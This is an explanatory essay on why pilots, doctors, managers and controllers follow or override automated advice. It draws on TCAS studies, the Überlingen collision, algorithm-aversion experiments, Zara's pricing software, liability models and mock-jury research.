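Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, studied airline pilots in a simulator that combined a cockpit with air traffic control. The pilots followed a controller's instructions in a busy stream of aircraft arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. Pritchett and Fleming urged them to use their best judgement to resolve conflicts with other traffic. Pilots complied fully with the TCAS command in 68% of runs, though on average they complied for 96.6% of the command's duration.

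Both figures can be true because most lapses must have been short. Pilots were out of compliance 3.4% of the time, all of it in the 32% of runs without full compliance. In those runs, they were therefore out of compliance for about 11% of the time on average, or about three seconds of a 30-second command. In a few runs, a pilot could still have ignored the command for much longer.

An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains about 33 feet every second, so a delay of a few seconds can matter. If TCAS tells the pilots to level off and they take eight seconds to begin instead of the expected five, they climb an extra 100 feet. If they begin on time but level off with half the expected acceleration, they climb about 70 extra feet.

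Surprise is one reason pilots respond slowly. The radar study found about one command lasting at least eight seconds for every 7,700 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years. The pilot then has five seconds to notice the command, understand it and start the manoeuvre, usually after a long uneventful period.

Training often removes the surprise of a real command. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots tend to react better in real encounters if their instructors did not warn them before commands in training. Pilots also get less practice with some of the harder commands. Only about 30% of training sessions include a command to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. Simulator studies may also overstate how well pilots respond, since volunteers in an experiment about traffic conflicts are likely to expect one.

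Divided attention is another reason. During an approach, pilots are also flying the aircraft, looking for traffic and listening to the controller, whose instructions may contradict TCAS. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* notes that pilots given conflicting information have reported confusion about what TCAS had told them to do. A confused pilot may choose the wrong manoeuvre while trying to follow the command. Training that included such conflicts increased compliance. Pritchett and Fleming also found that training helped, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, which suggests that lack of practice was a bigger problem than lack of information.

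Unintended deviations are harder to recognise in prescribing, because the software records any dismissed alert as an override. In Riyadh, doctors gave no reason for 38% of overrides. When they typed one, 68% of the entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". These doctors meant to close the alert, but some may have done so without reading it, and so without deciding against its advice.

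## Distrust, self-confidence and the wish for control

People sometimes override advice that is accurate, easy to act on and takes account of everything they know. They may distrust the system, trust their own judgement more, or want to make the decision themselves.

Researchers cannot tell from an override alone which of these causes led to it, or whether it mattered that the advisor was a machine. Suppose a shop manager shifts their own sales estimate a quarter of the way towards a software forecast. If the manager would shift it just as far towards the same forecast from a colleague, the cause is a general reluctance to take advice, not algorithm aversion. To isolate algorithm aversion, researchers have to present the same advice as coming from a person or from an algorithm, or let people choose between the two.

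### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers. They predicted the class percentile that real MBA students had achieved, using facts such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, so participants had no information that the model lacked.

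One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were. Another saw the model's predictions and their accuracy, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

The model predicted better than the participants but was far from perfect. Its predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for theirs, and would have earned them $1.78 of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for their own. The model therefore missed the five-percentile target more than eight times in ten, and someone who watched it for 15 rounds would typically have seen about 12 misses.

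In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's results and the person's, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even participants who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not seen its results. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

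Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it even when its advantage over them was larger. In two online experiments, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another experiment, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose the model. Reluctance to give up their own predictions therefore cannot fully explain the effect.

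Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would think little of their own mistake, but many would lose confidence in a navigation system that made the same one.

Some of that lost confidence is reasonable, because people expected too much of the model before they saw its results. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got about 6 right, and the participants about 2.

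But that does not justify switching to a worse forecaster. Participants who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to get 16 states exactly right and themselves to get only 9. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Trust minus self-confidence

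An older theory says that people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray, in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Participants generally used the automatic controllers when their trust in them exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when it did not. In its simplest form, the theory is:

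tendency to use the system = trust in the system − confidence in oneself

People who trust a system more do not necessarily use it more. Suppose a novice rates their trust in a system at 5 out of 10 and their own ability at 3, while an expert gives the system 7 and themselves 9. The expert trusts the system more than the novice does but is more likely to override it, because they trust their own ability even more.

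Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. Subtracting the average ratings shows how the balance shifted in two of the experiments:

| What participants had seen | MBA students | Airline passengers, larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No results | +0.34 | +0.83 |
| Their own results only | +0.70 | +0.83 |
| The model's results only | −0.11 | +0.51 |
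| Both | −0.03 | +0.46 |

In both experiments, seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves. Most of this change came from lower confidence in the model. In the MBA experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average self-confidence differed much less, at 2.70 and 2.60. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing between the model and themselves, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

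Self-confidence can also change while trust stays about the same. In the second experiment, 206 people saw both sets of results for MBA students. Some earned a dollar for each prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to get within five percentiles or keep their average error small. Those with the looser target were more confident in themselves (3.20, compared with 2.67) but about equally confident in the model (2.84, compared with 2.73), and they chose the model less often. The looser target made success easier for the model too, but participants seem to have taken this into account only when judging themselves.

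The subtraction doesn't explain everything. Most people who were equally confident in the model and in the human forecaster chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. One way to allow for this is to add a threshold, b, so that people use the system only when:

trust in the system − confidence in oneself > b

A positive b means that the system has to seem better than the person, not just as good. A wish for control could produce this threshold when people choose between the system and themselves.

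### A small amount of control

If people want control for its own sake, giving them a little should make them more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking people to predict students' percentile scores on a maths test. They told participants that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between its predictions and their own.

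When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, only about a third chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, about three-quarters chose it. They made better predictions, because most would otherwise have relied on their own judgment.

The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a second experiment, about 70% of people chose the model whether they could adjust it by 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles, compared with just under half of those who could not adjust it. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, so people were probably not hoping for greater accuracy. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, though not necessarily much.

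Air traffic controllers sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it matches their own earlier decisions. In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 16 controllers resolve conflicts between simulated aircraft. The controllers later faced disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice that supposedly came from an automated system. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but still rejected about a quarter of their own.

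These controllers may have wanted to make the decision themselves, or distrusted anything that came from a machine. They are very unlikely to have objected to an unfamiliar way of solving the problem, because the solutions they rejected were their own. They may also have been inconsistent. A controller who would solve the same conflict differently one time in four could reject a quarter of their old solutions without any prejudice against machines. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often controllers repeat a solution when they have no advice, and how often they reject their own solutions when they think a colleague suggested them.

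### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from other people. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and then revised their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The paper found the same preference when participants forecast the popularity of songs and how attracted one person would be to another.

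A person can prefer algorithmic advice and still use too little of it. If two estimates have independent errors, with typical sizes s for the person and a for the advisor, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of:

s² / (s² + a²)

The ideal weight on the advice is 0.5 if the person and the advisor are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the advisor's errors are half as large. Someone who gives such an advisor a weight of 0.45 shows no aversion to algorithms but still departs too far from the advice.

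The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in the human forecaster. Both teams therefore found that people think well of an algorithm before they see how it performs.

People are also less willing to rely on an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement than when it is another person's. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose whose estimate to use, 88% preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this comparison is between two separate experiments. An operator with an automated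 advisor is usually choosing between its advice and their own judgement, which is the situation in which people favour the algorithm less.

Whether people prefer advice from a person or a computer also depends on the task. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends rather than software to recommend books, films and jokes. In another study they cite, people who imagined being patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation to have an operation than a computer's. But people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought a computer had produced it.

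One explanation is that people expect algorithms to miss what is special about an individual. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in four of their experiments to compare a model with a human forecaster. In all four, participants thought the model weighed information more consistently and the person learned better from mistakes. They also thought the person was better at treating each case individually when the task was to predict students' success, but not when it was to rank states by airline traffic.

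### Experts

Logg and colleagues also compared members of the public with national-security professionals whose work includes forecasting. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also gave little weight to advice from people, so they seem to have been confident in their own judgement rather than specifically averse to algorithms.

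Experienced doctors show a similar pattern. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. Their diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's answer in 79% of those cases.

| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Switched to the AI's diagnosis | Correct after rejecting it |
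|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 |

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as the senior residents did, but were no more likely to be right when they did. The numbers are small, and rank is only a rough guide to confidence. Across all the clinicians, the final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they switched and 32% of those where they did not.

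The same doctor may also respond differently to advice on familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes nine primary-care physicians who planned a patient's care and then reviewed an AI's recommendations. They left their plans unchanged in 22% of primary-care cases and 7.5% of specialist cases.

Lee and Moray's theory would predict this if the physicians trusted the AI equally in both settings but were less sure of themselves outside their own field. They may also have had good reasons to reject some of its suggestions. A language model can easily list every textbook test, but a physician has to consider the length of a visit and the price of a referral. Knowledge of these practical limits is probably most useful in familiar cases.

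### The same advice with different labels

Experiments that vary the label on advice are the most direct test of whether people object to algorithms as such. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. But wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it had, so the radiologists' lower ratings of AI-labelled advice did not protect them from its errors.

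Results from more recent studies of large language models also differ between doctors and the public. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026), a news article, describes a randomised study of doctors on internal-medicine faculties. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought it came from AI or a specialist.

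This is good evidence that those doctors did not strongly dislike AI. But equal adoption rates do not show that the doctors could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Doctors also tend to ask for a consultation when they are unsure of themselves, so they may be less receptive to AI advice on problems they handle every day.

*Real world human LLM interactions* (2026) also found little effect of knowing the source. Physicians gave similar ratings to answers to clinical questions whether they knew a language model had written them or did not know the source. This comparison is less direct, because people wrote some of the answers in the blind stage.

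*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two experiments in which 2,280 members of the public read identical medical advice. Participants who thought an AI had helped to produce the advice rated it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, even when they were told that a human physician had also been involved.

Attributing advice to an AI rather than a person may make little difference in practice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants read advice for an imagined patient, attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. With the other tested factors set aside, the attribution explained about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the patient should take it. Participants in such experiments might also behave differently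 if they were ill themselves.

People's opinion of a piece of advice can also affect who they think wrote it. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* asked psychologists and psychotherapists to judge psychological advice without telling them who had written it. They could not reliably tell the AI's advice from an expert's and, on the whole, preferred the AI's. Yet 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This could reflect prejudice against AI, or the participants may have assumed that the better advice came from the expert. Only an experiment that labels the advice as AI or expert at random can rule out the second explanation.

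*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) varied the labels on answers and found that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. It also found that people trusted AI answers too much, so a preference for doctors can exist alongside excessive trust in AI.

### Is there still a general aversion to algorithms?

The trade magazine Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. That share does not measure the size of the effect, and it depends on what each study counts as aversion. For example, people who prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's may still prefer the algorithm's to a colleague's.

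People do not generally reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. They do tend to turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and members of the public are somewhat less willing to follow medical advice labelled as coming from AI. Among professionals, there is better evidence for reluctance to give up their own judgement than for dislike of algorithms. That reluctance would remain even if designers persuaded everyone that algorithms give better advice than people.

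Professionals may also worry about how they look to others. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional physician. The clinicians rated the physician as less skilled if generative AI was the main tool for making the decision than if the physician did not use it. Using AI only to check a decision also lowered the rating, but by less. Even a doctor who trusts an AI's advice completely may therefore have a reason to be seen overriding it.

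## Conflicting goals, orders and legal blame

An operator can trust an automated advisor and still not follow its recommendation. The advisor's designers may have given it a goal the operator does not share, or someone with authority may order the opposite. Operators also answer for the results, and fear of blame can make them follow advice they think is wrong.

### Clearing stock or earning revenue

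The Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds clearance sales for about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices, of which there may be hundreds, usually every week. Managers long relied on a rule of thumb, dividing an item's remaining stock by its weekly sales to estimate when it would run out and usually cutting the price if that was after the end of the sales.

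In 2008 Zara tested software designed instead to bring in the most revenue, even if some stock remains unsold. It forecasts demand and recommends prices. Suppose a shop has 240 shirts priced at €20, sells 30 a week and has six weeks left to sell them. Selling them all would take eight weeks, so the old rule calls for a lower price. At €20, the shop would sell 180 shirts for €3,600. If it had to cut the price to €14 to sell all 240, it would earn only €3,360.

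The software raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot in two countries, and Zara expected managers to adopt its prices willingly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined what managers did over seven sales campaigns, starting in winter 2010. Managers of Zara's own stores had to use the software but could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it altogether. In the first campaign, both groups often set a different price:

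| Price set, winter 2010 | Zara's own stores (34 countries) | Franchises (22 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower than recommended | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher than recommended | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The software's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%. In both groups, the chance of a deviation rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that an item's stock would last at the current rate of sales. This suggests managers were still trying to clear stock. That goal does not explain why they sometimes set higher prices than the software recommended, but the old rule might, since it did not call for a cut on items already selling fast enough.

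Each additional price that managers had to set within a product group raised the chance of a deviation by 2.6 percentage points in Zara's own stores but lowered it by 1.5 points in franchises, though the evidence for franchises is weaker. Managers had traditionally reduced their workload by merging price levels, which company rules did not let them split again. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers instead left the more complicated decisions to the software.

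Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so they stood to gain from the higher revenue the software was designed to produce. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore attribute the conflict to what managers focused on. Managers' reports had always emphasised stock and speed of sales, and the software's screen kept those figures prominent. The researchers acknowledge that price records cannot prove what managers were thinking.

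Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added a score for each product group, equal to clearance revenue divided by what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, so that managers could judge the current score against it. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to the change in Zara's own stores.

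Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The managers of Zara's own stores had also asked for the changes, and if the changes affected them too, the estimate of 9.5 points is too low. The effect was largest, at 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, while those who had followed the most became about 5 points less likely to follow them. Some of that pattern probably arose because people with extreme records tend to move back towards the average anyway. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

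IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue. Their decisions may not explain the whole difference, because weak demand lowers revenue directly and also leaves more unsold stock, which makes managers more likely to deviate.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Nobody ordered Zara's managers to clear their stock. Pilots, however, sometimes receive two direct orders that contradict each other.

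On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the traffic while a colleague rested, and noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last 50 seconds in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

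| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew complies | TCAS commands a climb just as the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
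| 13 | Crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A simulation later showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately.

The Tupolev crew heard the command to climb. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed it out, and the instructor in charge answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had already begun to descend, and the controller's second order interrupted their discussion. The controller also reported traffic at 36,000 feet to their right, but the Boeing was to their left and had begun to descend as well. Russia argued that the crew could not have followed TCAS at that point, because they were already below 36,000 feet and believed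 that the other aircraft was above them.

The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded, because the equipment could not yet send its commands to the ground automatically and a busy radio channel kept the Boeing crew from reporting their descent sooner. TCAS had no information about the controller's order, and only the Tupolev crew received instructions from both.

The crew's manual gave conflicting guidance on whether to obey the controller or TCAS. It described keeping a visual lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. The crew had no simulator training with TCAS, and according to their airline, none of the pilots had ever received a real TCAS command.

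### How the rules changed

International rules were not much clearer in 2002. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but only in an attachment. European guidance from 1998 did tell pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the Tupolev crew's decision and the controller's late instruction.

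ICAO has since limited that discretion to commands that would endanger the aircraft. Visual contact is not a valid excuse, as EUROCONTROL stresses.

The FAA allowed US airlines an additional exception in an October 2001 circular, which the BFU quotes. Pilots did not have to follow a TCAS command if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could use that sighting to ensure separation. For example, if a pilot about to land sees a light aircraft pass safely below and TCAS commands a climb, the pilot has to climb and abandon the landing under ICAO's rule but could continue under the US exception. The FAA added that a crew that did not respond to a command effectively took responsibility for the safety of the flight.

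Germany also had an exception for visual contact in 2000, but it was narrower. Pilots who saw the other aircraft could stay on their flight path if they judged that no change was needed, but they were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command.

A visual exception avoids some needless manoeuvres, but pilots have to decide for themselves whether they have seen enough. The Tupolev's commander reported seeing the Boeing 56 seconds before the collision, but the BFU concluded that nobody could reliably judge the Boeing's height or direction on such a dark night. A crew in that position would not meet the US condition but might well believe they did.

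Pilots do not always follow a clear rule. In June 2011, a controller's error put an airliner and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting courses over Switzerland. TCAS commanded the jet's crew to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction to descend, against their company's procedures. The two aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at the company, and the investigators could not explain their decision.

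### When a failed override costs more

The US circular made crews responsible for the consequences of not responding to TCAS. An operator who overrides advice and turns out to be wrong may face more blame than one who makes the same mistake while following advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how this difference in blame affects decisions.

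In their model, an operator chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a doctor can order a scan or send the patient home. If the patient is healthy, the scan causes a loss C in money and worry. If the patient is ill, sending them home causes harm H. As with the threshold for a single alert, the doctor should order the scan only if the probability of illness is above C/(C + H).

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that the recommendation becomes a reference point against which the doctor measures the outcome. If the software recommends a scan and the doctor sends home a patient who turns out to be ill, the doctor suffers an extra personal cost D. The patient's harm is the same as before, but the doctor now orders the scan whenever:

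probability of illness > C / (C + H + D)

Suppose C is 1, H is 9 and D is 10. The right threshold is 1/10, or 10%, but the doctor acts on a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. Now take 100 patients who each have a 7% chance of being ill, after the doctor has considered everything, including the software's advice to scan. On average, 93 of them are healthy and 7 are ill:

| Decision | Cost to patients | Cost as the doctor experiences it |
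|---|---|---|
| Scan all 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Send all 100 home | 63 | 133 |

Sending these patients home would be better, but the doctor scans them, which adds 30 units of cost. The doctor hasn't misjudged the risk and doesn't trust the software too much. Better information about the software's accuracy would not change the decision unless it moved the doctor's estimate of the risk below 5%.

The same mechanism can work in the other direction. If the software recommends sending the patient home, the doctor may face an extra penalty E for ordering a scan that proves unnecessary. The threshold then rises to (C + E)/(C + H + E). With E equal to 2, it would be 25%, so the doctor would send home some patients who should have a scan. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this effect to be weaker in practice. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

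McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty for wrongly overriding a recommendation makes operators follow recommendations more often and never improves the average outcome. As the penalty grows without limit, operators deviate only when they are certain of being right. A recommendation can even make outcomes worse than no recommendation would. If a doctor knew that the software recommended scans at random, the advice would contain no information, but the doctor might still order a recommended scan because a lawyer could later point to the ignored recommendation.

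Lawsuits and audits are one reason for the extra cost. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the doctor treats the recommended scan as the starting point, harm to a patient sent home feels like a loss, and the money saved on a healthy patient feels like a gain. If losses count twice as much as gains, D equals H, and the threshold in the example falls from 10% to 5.3% even if nobody sues.

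The model shows what would follow from such costs but does not measure them. Participants in most of the laboratory experiments described earlier did not face lawsuits or audits, so those experiments may underestimate how readily professionals follow cautious advice at work.

### What mock juries decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested whether a rejected warning makes jurors harsher. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, members of the public judged a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version, but the role of AI varied. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives two of the results below, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face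 legal jeopardy*, gives the third:

| What participants heard about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| AI had also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI had flagged a bleed | 72.9% |

In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff, again more than when AI had agreed with the radiologist.

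In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient was about 17 points higher when the radiologist had rejected an AI warning than when AI was not mentioned, but only about 6 points lower when the AI had also missed the bleed. A radiologist who uses AI therefore seems to have more to lose from rejecting a correct warning than to gain from the AI making the same mistake. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the difference between 50% when the AI agreed and 72.9% when its warning was rejected is part of the extra cost D.

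Jurors have some reason to be harsher on a radiologist who rejects an AI's warning, because the warning is evidence and should prompt a second look. But the evidence is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms, and the warnings that radiologists correctly reject never reach a court. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to side against the radiologist.

The care a doctor visibly takes also affects legal blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in March 2026, in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors took part. 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read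 it twice. The override and the harm were the same in both cases, so participants were judging how the radiologist had reached the decision. But a second reading takes time, which could cancel some of the benefit of using AI.

Doctors may also fear blame for following unusual advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians who had accepted or rejected AI advice, some of it for non-standard treatment. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow such advice are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. If so, doctors may sometimes override AI advice because they fear liability more than the actual legal risk justifies.

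These are judgements of hypothetical cases, and real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents for how AI changes a doctor's liability. But doctors can act on a fear of lawsuits before any court has ruled. Bernstein worries that they will practise more defensive medicine, ordering extra tests mainly to protect themselves. They could then follow AI warnings they doubt. They could also override reassuring AI advice, since half of the participants sided with the patient even when AI had found nothing.

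### Legal protection and the power to override

Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that people do this because they see the physician as in control of the technology.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Mock jurors' responses to error rates suggest that disclosure could help doctors who override AI.

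A shield from liability that covered only doctors who had followed the AI's advice would make overriding riskier by comparison, giving doctors another reason to comply with advice they believed was wrong. Covering reasonable overrides as well would avoid creating that incentive.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

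The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators who can override a system may still hold back because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. For example, a hospital could allow its doctors to override a system but discipline those whose overrides turned out badly.

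## What operators learn from following or overriding

Operators often never find out whether the advice they followed or overrode was right. A doctor who follows a drug alert and prescribes something else does not learn whether the original combination would have done harm. A doctor who overrides alerts learns slowly, because most overrides cause no harm. Suppose 20% of alerts are correct, and overriding a correct one harms the patient one time in 20. Then 1% of overrides end in harm, and a doctor who overrides 100 alerts has a 37% chance of seeing no harm. That doctor may conclude that the alerts are not worth reading.

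### Learning only from the patients who have a biopsy

A mathematical model in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows how seeing only some outcomes can mislead even someone with no prejudice against machines. In the model, a doctor decides, patient after patient, whether to do a biopsy. The doctor has their own opinion and a recommendation from software, which may be better or worse than the doctor at telling who has cancer. The doctor finds out whether the software was right only by doing the biopsy, and otherwise keeps the same opinion of it.

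Suppose better software would recommend a biopsy for 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without, and worse software for 60% and 20%. Under Bayes' rule, a correct recommendation to do a biopsy multiplies the odds that the software is the better kind by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A needless biopsy multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and correct advice against a biopsy by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A doctor who starts out undecided might see these five patients:

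| Patient | Software recommends | Doctor's choice | Cancer? | What the doctor learns about the software | Belief that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Yes | It was right | 60% |
| 2 | Biopsy | Biopsy | No | It was wrong | 43% |
| 3 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Yes | Nothing | 43% |
| 4 | No biopsy | No biopsy | No | Nothing | 43% |
| 5 | No biopsy | Biopsy | No | It was right | 46% |

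The software was right about four of the five patients. If the doctor had known all five results, the doctor's belief would have risen to 59%. The doctor does not yet know that overriding the advice for patient 3 left a cancer undetected.

Seeing more patients does not necessarily help the doctor judge the software. Suppose the software is the better kind, 5% of patients have cancer, and the doctor follows every recommendation. Out of 1,000 patients, the software recommends biopsies for 45 with cancer and 95 without. The doctor therefore sees about two mistakes for every success. Each set of two mistakes and one success multiplies the odds that the software is the better kind by 0.375, so the doctor loses confidence in it. Much of the evidence in the software's favour comes from the 855 healthy patients it correctly spared a biopsy, but the doctor never finds out that those recommendations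 were right.

Once the doctor's confidence in the software is low enough, the doctor relies on their own judgement and does some biopsies that the software advised against. Most of those patients turn out to be healthy, so the doctor's confidence recovers and they start following the software again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough. With the error rates in the example, that means no more than about 16% of patients have it.

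The doctor can also come to trust bad software. Suppose the software is the worse kind and half of the patients have cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, a doctor who follows it does 300 biopsies that find cancer and 100 that do not. Every three successes and one mistake multiply the doctor's odds that the software is the better kind by about 1.7, so the doctor grows more confident, unaware of the 200 cancers that the software missed. The doctor may never correct this belief. A doctor who happened to distrust the software early on would do more biopsies against its advice and find some of the missed cancers, and so could learn that the software is the worse kind.

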